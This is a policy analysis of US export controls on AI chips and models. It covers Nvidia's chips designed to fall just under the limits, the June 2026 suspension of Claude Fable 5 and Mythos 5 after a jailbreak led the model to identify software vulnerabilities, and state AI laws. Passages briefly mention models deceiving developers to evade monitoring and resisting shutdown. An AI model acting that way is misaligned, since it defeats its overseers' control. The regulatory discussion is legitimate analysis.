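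EU legislators regulate how a system behaves in use, and they decided to tolerate the risk from older designs. American officials want to limit how much computing power reaches China, and each extra chip adds to the total whether its design is old or new. An exemption for older product lines would have defeated the export rule, but an exemption for goods already in transit weakens it very little.

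Chips that have already been exported are in practice exempt for as long as they work, because an export rule applies when goods or services move. The 2022 rule also let exporters repair lawfully exported chips and update their software, except for certain uses such as supercomputers in China. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia had needed a licence to sell the H800 to China since October 2023.

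The 2022 rule also protected some people and business arrangements:

- **Existing access to technology.** US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. Foreign nationals who already had lawful access to some less advanced chip technology could keep receiving the same technology, but needed a licence for anything beyond it.
- **Supply chains through China.** Companies based outside China and certain other countries could keep assembling, testing and distributing restricted chips in China until 7 April 2023, provided the final customers were elsewhere. This was a true grace period. In 2023 the bureau issued a similar permission that ran to the end of 2025.

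### Chips built to fit under the limit

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, responded to the 2022 limit by selling Chinese customers chips just below it. The table compares Nvidia's published specifications with the limits for data-centre chips.

| Nvidia chip | Processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 limit | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Above | Above |
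| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Below | Above |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Above | Above |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Below | Above |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Below | Below |

The A800, which Nvidia announced in November 2022, was an A100 with slower links. For the H800, which followed in 2023, Nvidia cut the link speed by more than half but did not change the calculating speed. Chinese companies could therefore lawfully buy a chip that calculated three times as fast as the A100, which they could not buy without a licence.

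A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) wrote that it had to extend its controls to chips below the 2022 limits that were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) described the added chips' training ability as "nearly comparable" to that of the chips already restricted.

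The October 2023 rules dropped link speed from the test, so any data-centre chip with a processing performance of 4,800 or more needed a licence. They also added performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that companies could not avoid the limit by replacing one powerful chip with several small ones. A chip with a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 was treated as strictly as one with a performance of 4,800 or more.

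A lower band covered chips with a performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could send these to China without a licence if they notified the bureau 25 days beforehand and officials did not object.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a performance of 2,368, which was 1.3% below the limit of 2,400. Its density of about 2.9 was too low for the other test, so Nvidia did not have to notify the bureau. Neither test counted memory speed, so the H20 could have faster memory than the H100 (about 4,000 GB/s against 3,350). Fast memory helps most when a trained model is answering users.

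The H800 is stronger evidence than the H20 that companies can defeat a threshold. The H800 lost little that mattered for training. The H20 had less than a sixth of the H100's calculating speed, and a government that sets a limit at 2,400 presumably accepts that companies will sell chips rated 2,368. Officials later decided that they had measured the wrong things, but the October 2023 limits greatly reduced the calculating speed of the chips Nvidia could sell in China.

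Companies that make chips to other firms' designs cannot always tell how a finished product will perform. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security told them to treat a design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign and make inquiries. By January 2025 the bureau had concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and pay another firm to package it into a more powerful product. The bureau reported persistent efforts to evade the controls but did not give a count.

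The Bureau of Industry and Security reversed the burden of proof by requiring factories to treat certain advanced chips as above the limit unless one of three exceptions applied. Factories had 15 days to comply with the new requirements, but the existing regulations stayed in force during that time.

### Letters that take effect at once

The bureau can also impose a licence requirement on one company, without changing the general rule, by sending it an "is informed" letter. The name comes from the legal wording, under which an exporter needs a licence once officials have informed it that it does. The 2022 rule added a new power of this kind for exports that might end up in Chinese supercomputers or advanced chip factories. Only the deputy assistant secretary for export administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give the notice. They can give it orally if they confirm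 it in writing within two working days. A company that has received no letter must still obey the general rule.

On 26 August 2022, six weeks before the first chip rule, the US government sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence to export certain chips to China. The letter covered the A100, the H100 and any future chip roughly as capable as the A100 or better. Nvidia warned investors that about $400 million of expected sales to China that quarter were at risk. The two weeks between the release of the October rule and the start of its chip limit therefore did not help Nvidia with these chips.

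In October 2023 officials used a letter to cancel lead time they had just granted. New licence requirements were due to start on 17 November. On 23 October, 25 days before that date, the government told Nvidia that they already applied to its data-centre chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. Nvidia told investors the next day that it expected no meaningful effect on its results in the near term, because demand was strong worldwide. Apple was in a similar position in 1999, when it had more orders for its G4 computer than it could fill.

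The H20 letter was far more expensive. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, or any chip that matched its memory speed or link speed, to China. Five days later it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia first estimated that unsold stock and commitments to suppliers would cost it up to $5.5 billion. It eventually recorded a charge of $4.5 billion, because it could reuse some of the materials, and reported that it could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. AMD expected to lose up to $800 million on a similar chip.

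Nvidia designed the H20 for China and had few other buyers for it, whereas in 2023 it could sell its chips elsewhere. A savings clause would have reduced the loss only slightly, because most of it came from warehouse stock and supply contracts, not goods already on the dock.

The letter also changed the threshold without an amendment to the regulations. Neither memory speed nor link speed was part of the published test for chips in April 2025, so a competitor reading the regulations would have concluded that it could sell a chip like the H20 freely. The public learned of the change because Nvidia and AMD are publicly traded and must disclose large losses. A privately owned company could receive such a letter without anyone outside knowing.

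Officials sometimes follow a letter with a general rule. Reuters reported in November 2024 that the Commerce Department had ordered TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, to stop supplying certain advanced chips to Chinese customers. Two months later, the department issued a due diligence rule for all factories. Such a letter stops the most important seller immediately and gives officials time to write a rule for everyone else, but other sellers can take its customers in the meantime.

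### Buying ahead of a rule

After the 2022 rule, companies asked the Bureau of Industry and Security for more notice, arguing that it would reduce confusion and mistakes. The bureau agreed, but said a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking machines and stockpile parts for supercomputers. This is a prediction, and the bureau gave no figures to support it.

The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips amid fears of new restrictions. About $1 billion was for 100,000 A800s due that year, and the rest was for chips due in 2024. The 2024 chips would have arrived too late, because a savings clause covers only goods already on their way and an order alone gives a buyer no protection.

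Nvidia's accounts give only weak evidence that Chinese buyers rushed to order chips before the 2023 rule. The company reported that sales of the newly restricted chips to China and the other affected countries had consistently made up 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue over the previous few quarters. If Chinese buyers had rushed more than other customers, that share should have risen. But Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so it may have been unable to fill extra Chinese orders. In the quarter after the rule, China's share fell to around 5%.

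Orders in early 2025 look more like a rush. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year. Nvidia's own numbers fit that report. It sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter before the letter, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter, for a total of about $15.1 billion.

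Nvidia's quarter began on 27 January, so it sold the $4.6 billion in 72 days, or about $64 million a day. The $2.5 billion it could not ship was due in the remaining 18 days, or about $139 million a day, roughly double the earlier rate. Fear of a ban could explain the planned increase, but companies often ship heavily at the end of a quarter, and DeepSeek's success that January had increased Chinese demand for chips that run AI models.

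At $139 million a day, 30 days' notice would have let about $4.2 billion of H20s into China, close to the $4.5 billion that Nvidia lost. When a company has built stock for a single market, notice long enough to spare it a loss also lets through most of the goods the government wants to stop. A government could instead block the sales at once and compensate the company for its stock, but none of these rules offered that.

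### The AI Diffusion Rule's four months

The bureau released the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Trump took office. It required a licence to export the most powerful chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and other low-risk buyers. It capped the number of chips that could go to most other countries. It also controlled the weights of closed AI models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more, the first US export limit of this kind. The rule took effect immediately, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May.

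On 13 May, two days before that date, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. It argued that the rule would have held back American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The announcement did not repeal the rule, but the department promised to publish a formal notice later and told its enforcement officers not to apply the rule in the meantime.

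Since the main duties had not started, the new administration had no refused licences to reconsider and few contracts to repair. Companies lost whatever they had spent on preparing, and some buyers had probably delayed their plans, but nobody had written off billions of dollars of stock. The same administration also changed its mind about the H20. In July 2025, three months after the letter, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it licences would be granted. By then Nvidia had already recorded the $4.5 billion charge.

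Lead time therefore makes it easier to undo a mistaken rule, but also to defeat a sound one, since opponents have months to lobby before anyone has seen the rule work. Nvidia publicly attacked the Diffusion Rule on the day of its release. The rule had too little effect to show whether the four months prevented a mistake or ended a useful safeguard, so the answer depends on one's view of the rule.

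The case for a long lead time was also stronger here than for chips bound for China, because most of the countries with new caps were not military rivals of the United States and a few months of extra purchases posed less danger. The risk was that Chinese companies would buy or rent chips through those countries before the caps began.

### Looser rules from January 2026

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its licensing policy for China. Until then, officials had presumed they would refuse a licence for chips above the limits. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The change took effect on the day of publication and needed no savings clause because it took no permission away from anyone.

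Officials named two chips as examples, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200's performance is 15,832, nearly seven times that of the H20, which the government had stopped Nvidia from selling nine months earlier. The MI325X has a performance of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s, so the new limits are just above the specifications of a chip already on sale. The limits on computers in the late 1990s were also based on what manufacturers were selling or about to release.

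The summary at the top of the rule limits the new policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule came out. This cut-off is closer to the EU's approach than to a savings clause, since it favours existing products over later ones. But the text that officials added to the regulations contains no such date. An exporter with a newer chip under both limits could argue that the chip qualifies, because only the regulation itself binds exporters.

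Another condition, a volume cap, does more to discourage special versions for China. For each product, an exporter may send China no more than half of the total processing performance it has shipped to customers in the United States since launch. If Nvidia has sold 200,000 units of a chip to American customers, it can apply to send up to 100,000 of the same chip to China. A chip made only for China, as the A800, H800 and H20 were, has no American sales, so the cap would allow no exports of it to China. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips perform as the exporter described.

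## The June 2026 US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, the instrument it had used to stop Nvidia's H20 sales, against two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The American company Anthropic had released them three days earlier. They share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and was released to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

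The order named two products and did not revise a threshold, because the government had published none for access to AI models. The closest public limit, in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, applied only to model weights. The order is still an extreme example of how a government can treat existing systems, because it restricted a model that people were already using and included no transition rule.

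### From release to withdrawal

| Date in 2026 | Event | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | General public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | Letter arrives at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and Anthropic shuts off both models that night | None | None |
| 26 June | Commerce Department approves a list of organisations | None | Listed organisations |
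| 30 June | Commerce Department withdraws the order | None until the next day | Listed organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | General public | Listed organisations, with more partners to follow |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the time the letter arrived. The reported 90 minutes' notice has a weaker source, an unnamed person close to the company cited in a Financial Times article, which The Irish Times reprinted as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Anthropic gave no such figure in either of its statements, and wrote in the second that the order "took effect immediately". Both accounts can be right if officials gave the company 90 minutes to carry out an order already in force, in which case the deadline was 6:51 p.m.

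Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence "until further notice" before exporting either model anywhere or giving it to any foreign person, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users, including Americans. Fortune (2026) reported the shutdown late that Friday.

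Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards) that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the company had any warning. An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and the company had refused.

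Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. People close to the matter also told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch days before the release. Both sides may be describing the same events accurately, because an informal request to withdraw a product is a kind of warning but has no legal force and sets no date.

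### Customers and staff

Companies that had built Fable 5 into their software lost access to it overnight, though Anthropic's older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that some companies might not know they were exposed, because their tools switched automatically to the newest model. It advised clients to find every tool that could call the two models and to work out which foreign staff could reach them, directly or through automated systems. Moving the work to another model could require a new review, for example if a customer contract limited which systems might handle the data.

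Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology firm with developers in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June (Stanciuc 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Mythos 5's users, who used it to defend computer systems, also lost access. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Financial Times that the order came just when allies were supposed to be using the model for cyber defence.

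Chinese buyers of Nvidia's chips kept them when the export rules tightened, but users of a hosted model have no copy of it, so the government could cut off existing customers as easily as new ones. A savings clause in such an order would have to protect something other than possession, such as contracts already signed or jobs already running.

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, except lawful permanent residents. Rozenshtein pointed out that it might therefore bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and the listed organisations on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5. Under the letter's wording, foreign employees could use the version with fewer safeguards but not the one with more for four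 days. The difference made some sense for outside customers, because the government knew who was on the Mythos list but anyone could sign up for Fable.

### What changed before the order ended

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new automated filter and reported that the filter blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

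Lutnick announced on 30 June that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", citing his department's evaluation of the remaining risks (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). It is hard to tell how much each change contributed to the decision. The filter addressed the specific complaint, while the promises concern future models.

### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

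To bar foreign nationals inside the United States from using the models, the government needs the deemed export rule, which treats showing them controlled technology as an export. But someone using a hosted model sends prompts and gets answers, while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, sets out the case that using Fable 5 does not release technology under US export rules. The user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. If using Fable 5 is not a release, the Commerce Department had no authority to bar foreign nationals in the United States from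 using it.

Past practice supports this reading. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote access to software is not an export. All three were still on the bureau's website in June. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such access under export control, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

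The government could reply that access amounts to release because a foreign laboratory can use it for distillation, as Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories do. The essay counters with the rule for ordinary programs, which excludes object code (the form of a program that a computer runs) from deemed exports, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The comparison weakens if distillation is much easier than this reconstruction, and the laboratories' persistence suggests that they find distillation worthwhile.

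Rozenshtein, who finds the government's authority "facially plausible", offers a different argument. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. This avoids the problem of release, because the user receives the answer. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and identified no controlled item that their answers would help to build. Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on all foreign use would need the further justification that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

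The order's worldwide scope is the weakest part of the government's case. One of the two provisions that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order also applied to Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown considers a finding of risk from the countries covered by that provision defensible on the public record but calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented.

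The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked in writing whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the same section requires (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, later told a House committee that no interagency review was required because letters of this kind do not go through the same process as licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

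The courts may not settle any of this, because the government withdrew the order a week after Legion LegalTech sued to have it cancelled.

### The case for acting without notice

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, a commentary by the export lawyer Loveless, presents the government's side. If officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later.

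Advance notice could have defeated the order's purpose. With a week's public warning, an attacker could have collected vulnerabilities and a foreign laboratory could have collected answers for distillation, and both could have kept them after the order took effect. The announcement would also have revealed that a way past the safeguards existed. The bureau had defended the sudden start of its 2022 chip rule in much the same way. The official who spoke to Axios wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, which the official said could happen within weeks.

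This argument is strong only if Fable 5 offered attackers something they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic tested at least eight other models, including some from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported that all of them could reproduce the one working attack demonstration in Amazon's report. If so, attackers lost little when Fable 5 went offline. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and covered only what Amazon had found. A better jailbreak might have obtained more from the model. Kessler told the committee that the government makes its own assessments of such risks, but it has not published the assessment behind the letter.

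Officials could also have warned Anthropic privately without alerting attackers. A few days' notice might have let the company find a way to block only foreign users, which was all the order demanded. Because the order came so suddenly, Anthropic blocked everyone. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had already refused a private request, officials had less reason to expect that more time would help.

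Urgency also does not explain why the order had no end date, since a letter that expired after two weeks unless renewed would have taken effect just as quickly. The four members of Congress asked what the criteria and timetable were for withdrawing the order. The 26 June letter did not set any either, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

### Rules since June

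On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The order gave the government no power to stop a release. Public accounts of the framework mention no obligation for the government to warn developers. Asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that firms now knew about the "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

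Restricting a model before its release avoids the transition problem because no customer depends on it yet, but everyone without early access has to wait. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, and called this a short-term step. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) covers both this case and Anthropic's. After the June order ended, Fortune (2026) wrote that the United States was in effect licensing the most advanced models while officially denying it.

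Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear even which models the framework covers. So no public rule sets how much warning a developer or its customers will get before the next such order. If the government and the companies have agreed on a period privately, customers cannot plan around it.

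Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would rate jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much skill they take to use and how easily others could find them. Governments could use the scale to decide when to act, although the companies they regulate would have written it. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could instead publish a control listing the technical features that concern it. This would give developers the threshold they lacked in June, but a separate rule would still have to set how long they had to comply.

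## US state AI laws and a proposed federal ban

When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 in June 2026, no federal rule specified which AI models the department could restrict. California already had a published threshold, and New York had adopted the same one, effective January 2027. Both states mainly require developers to publish documents and report serious incidents. A bill introduced in Congress in September 2026 would instead ban some models.

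### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Developers had 94 days to prepare, or 110 if they began on 13 September, when the Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

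*California SB 53* (2025, full text in AGORA) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun training one and intends to use that much compute. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had annual revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

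| Duty | Who must comply | Does it apply to models released before 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks | Large frontier developers | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | Yes |
| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it | All frontier developers | Yes |
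| Publish a transparency report on a model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Only when the developer releases a substantially modified version |

The act has no grandfathering clause or grace period. The transparency report needs neither, because it is due only when a developer releases something. The other duties cover all of a developer's frontier models, whatever their age.

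Few incidents will qualify for reporting. Most categories require a death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An incident can also qualify if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. The 15 days run from discovery, so on a literal reading, a developer that learned in January 2026 of an incident from the previous November would have had to report it.

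### A model released in 2025 and updated in 2026

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and released it in June 2025. From 1 January 2026 the company's framework had to cover the model, but the company did not have to publish a transparency report. In February 2026 it fixed a fault that made the model refuse harmless requests, presumably too small a change to require a report. In March it released a version with much more training in computer security. If that version counted as substantially modified, the company had to publish a report by the day of release.

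California's SB 53 largely lets large developers decide when a modified model needs a new report. It does not define "substantially modified", but requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it determines that a model has changed enough. The state can enforce that test, since breaking the framework carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue for. A developer can loosen its test, but must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

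A developer could put off an update to avoid the report, as Huber warned developers might with such triggers, but it has little to gain because the report takes little work. The report has to list basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, and a large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' involvement. A model card, which many developers already publish with a release, is enough if it contains this information. SB 53 also avoids the EU's difficulty with old training data, because the report does not have to describe what the model was trained on.

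In the EU, by contrast, the original developer keeps its 2027 deadline after an update unless it carries out a new large pre-training run. The March version would probably still be exempt there, but in California it would be the first version to need a report.

Two other cases are less clear:

- **A model that grows past the threshold.** If a developer released a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and added 3 × 10^25 in 2026, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26. The updated version would then be the developer's first frontier model, and the developer would owe a report on releasing it. It would have no extra time to comply, but it could see the duty coming, because it chose how much training to add.
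- **Changes by another company.** If a small company fine-tunes the 2 × 10^26 FLOP model with 10^24 FLOP of its own, it is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition refers to compute that "the person has used". The original developer did not release the modified version either, so possibly nobody has to report on it.

A company can also become subject to the heavier duties without changing any model. If its revenue was $400 million in 2025 and $600 million in 2026, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027, and its framework must cover the models it already has. SB 53 gives it no extra time to write the framework. In practice, the company would know from its sales months before the year ended that it was likely to cross the revenue threshold.

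### New York's RAISE Act

New York changed the threshold in its AI law before the law took effect. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and legislators agreed to amend it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Developers have 280 days from that date until the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

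The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of a covered model and the same $500 million revenue test for large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that legislators cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

The new test moved some companies between tiers. A start-up that spent $300 million on training but had little revenue would have been a large developer under the original bill but is not one now. The old cost test would also have weakened over time. As compute became cheaper, a 10^26 FLOP run would eventually have cost less than $100 million, and new models of that size would have fallen outside the law without legislators voting to exempt them.

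The final law has two tiers of duties. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it requires companies to publish risk management documents, file disclosures and report safety incidents. Legislators replaced much of their text with California's, so New York probably also requires a report on a model when a company releases or substantially modifies it. If so, the March 2026 update in the example would not need a New York report, because the company released it nine months before the law took effect, but the next substantial update would need a report in both states.

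New York can also fill gaps by writing rules, while California would need a new law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the act. If its powers extend that far, the office might define what counts as a substantial modification or give newly covered companies time to comply.

### How California can change its threshold

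SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department can only advise, so the 10^26 figure stays in force until the legislature amends the act.

The department has to consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and consult companies, academics and developers of open-source models. It must also prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training whether it will be covered. The last criterion favours compute over measured ability, for the reason Heim and Koessler gave. The second favours measured ability, since many developers do not publish their compute. The act does not require the department to consider what should happen to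 existing models when a definition changes.

Legislators wrote SB 53 to follow the frontier while sparing smaller companies behind it, which suggests a threshold that rises as training runs grow. But they also wrote that models behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that California might then need more legislation.

SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature and came into force three months later. On the same timetable, a threshold change recommended at the end of 2026 would take effect in January 2028.

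Because the act ties the transparency report to releases, a lower threshold would disrupt existing models less in California than in the EU. If the legislature cut the threshold to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and already on sale would become a frontier model when the amendment took effect. Its developer would have to report critical incidents from that day, but would not need a transparency report until it substantially modified the model. A large developer would also need a framework immediately, unless legislators allowed more time. A higher threshold would exempt the models below it, though the legislature would need to specify whether a developer must still report an incident it discovered shortly before the change.

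### Federal pre-emption

A federal law could end these duties sooner than any state amendment. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts (overrides) it, or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The state can also accept compliance with equivalent federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law, so either the agencies would have to persuade a court or Congress would have to act. One House bill, described in Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), would temporarily suspend certain state AI laws.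 The House sent it to committees in December 2025, and it had gone no further by June 2026.

A temporary suspension would probably leave a permanent gap in transparency reporting. If it covered SB 53, a developer that released a model during the suspension would not have to publish the transparency report California requires. The model would already be on the market when the suspension ended, so the developer would not have to publish a report until it released a substantially modified version. Companies could therefore gain by releasing models before the suspension ended.

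California used an earlier cut-off to prevent a similar problem with its own cities. SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted on or after 1 January 2025 that govern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The governor signed the act nine months after that date, so a city could not gain an exemption by passing an ordinance while the bill was under debate.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

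Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on advanced AI. It would also ban systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence.

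The definition of superintelligence became narrower in those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's September summary, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The bill as introduced covers only systems that exceed those abilities or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The narrower definition gives existing models limited protection, because a model that falls short of it can still have a precursor trait.

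The bill lists six such traits, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, to hack into computers by bypassing restrictions, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of them, and that the ban also covers internal use.

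The word "possess" matters most for existing models, because a company could stop selling a model and still break the law by keeping its weights. Anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model with one of the traits could also break the law by keeping it. Sanders and Casar's summary lists no exemption for systems already in use and no period for winding them down. They propose that a new federal agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Supervised removal could let an owner keep an existing model in altered form, but only if the owner could lawfully hold it during the work.

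*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives the pause's compute threshold as 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, with no fixed end date. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Delay by officials would prolong the stricter rule under this bill, whereas it prolonged the looser standard for Huber's hazardous-waste sites.

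The pause affects existing models less than the ban on traits does, because it stops further work but does not clearly require a company to withdraw a model it already sells. Fixing a fault in that model might still count as further work.

### The objection that the bill covers today's AI

Reason's main criticism is that the bill would outlaw the leading models already in use. It cites the sponsors' September press release, in which Sanders and Casar said that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits.

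The research trait can be read in more than one way. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice an earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Reason accepts that people could dispute whether this "greatly" accelerates research, but notes that the bill does not qualify "automate" in the same way. A court could still read "automate" to mean the whole research process, which would exclude a model that only writes code and runs experiments for human researchers. The press release supports the broader reading, but it would carry little weight against the statute's wording. The hacking trait is harder for the sponsors to explain away, since it does not depend on how much of a job the model does.

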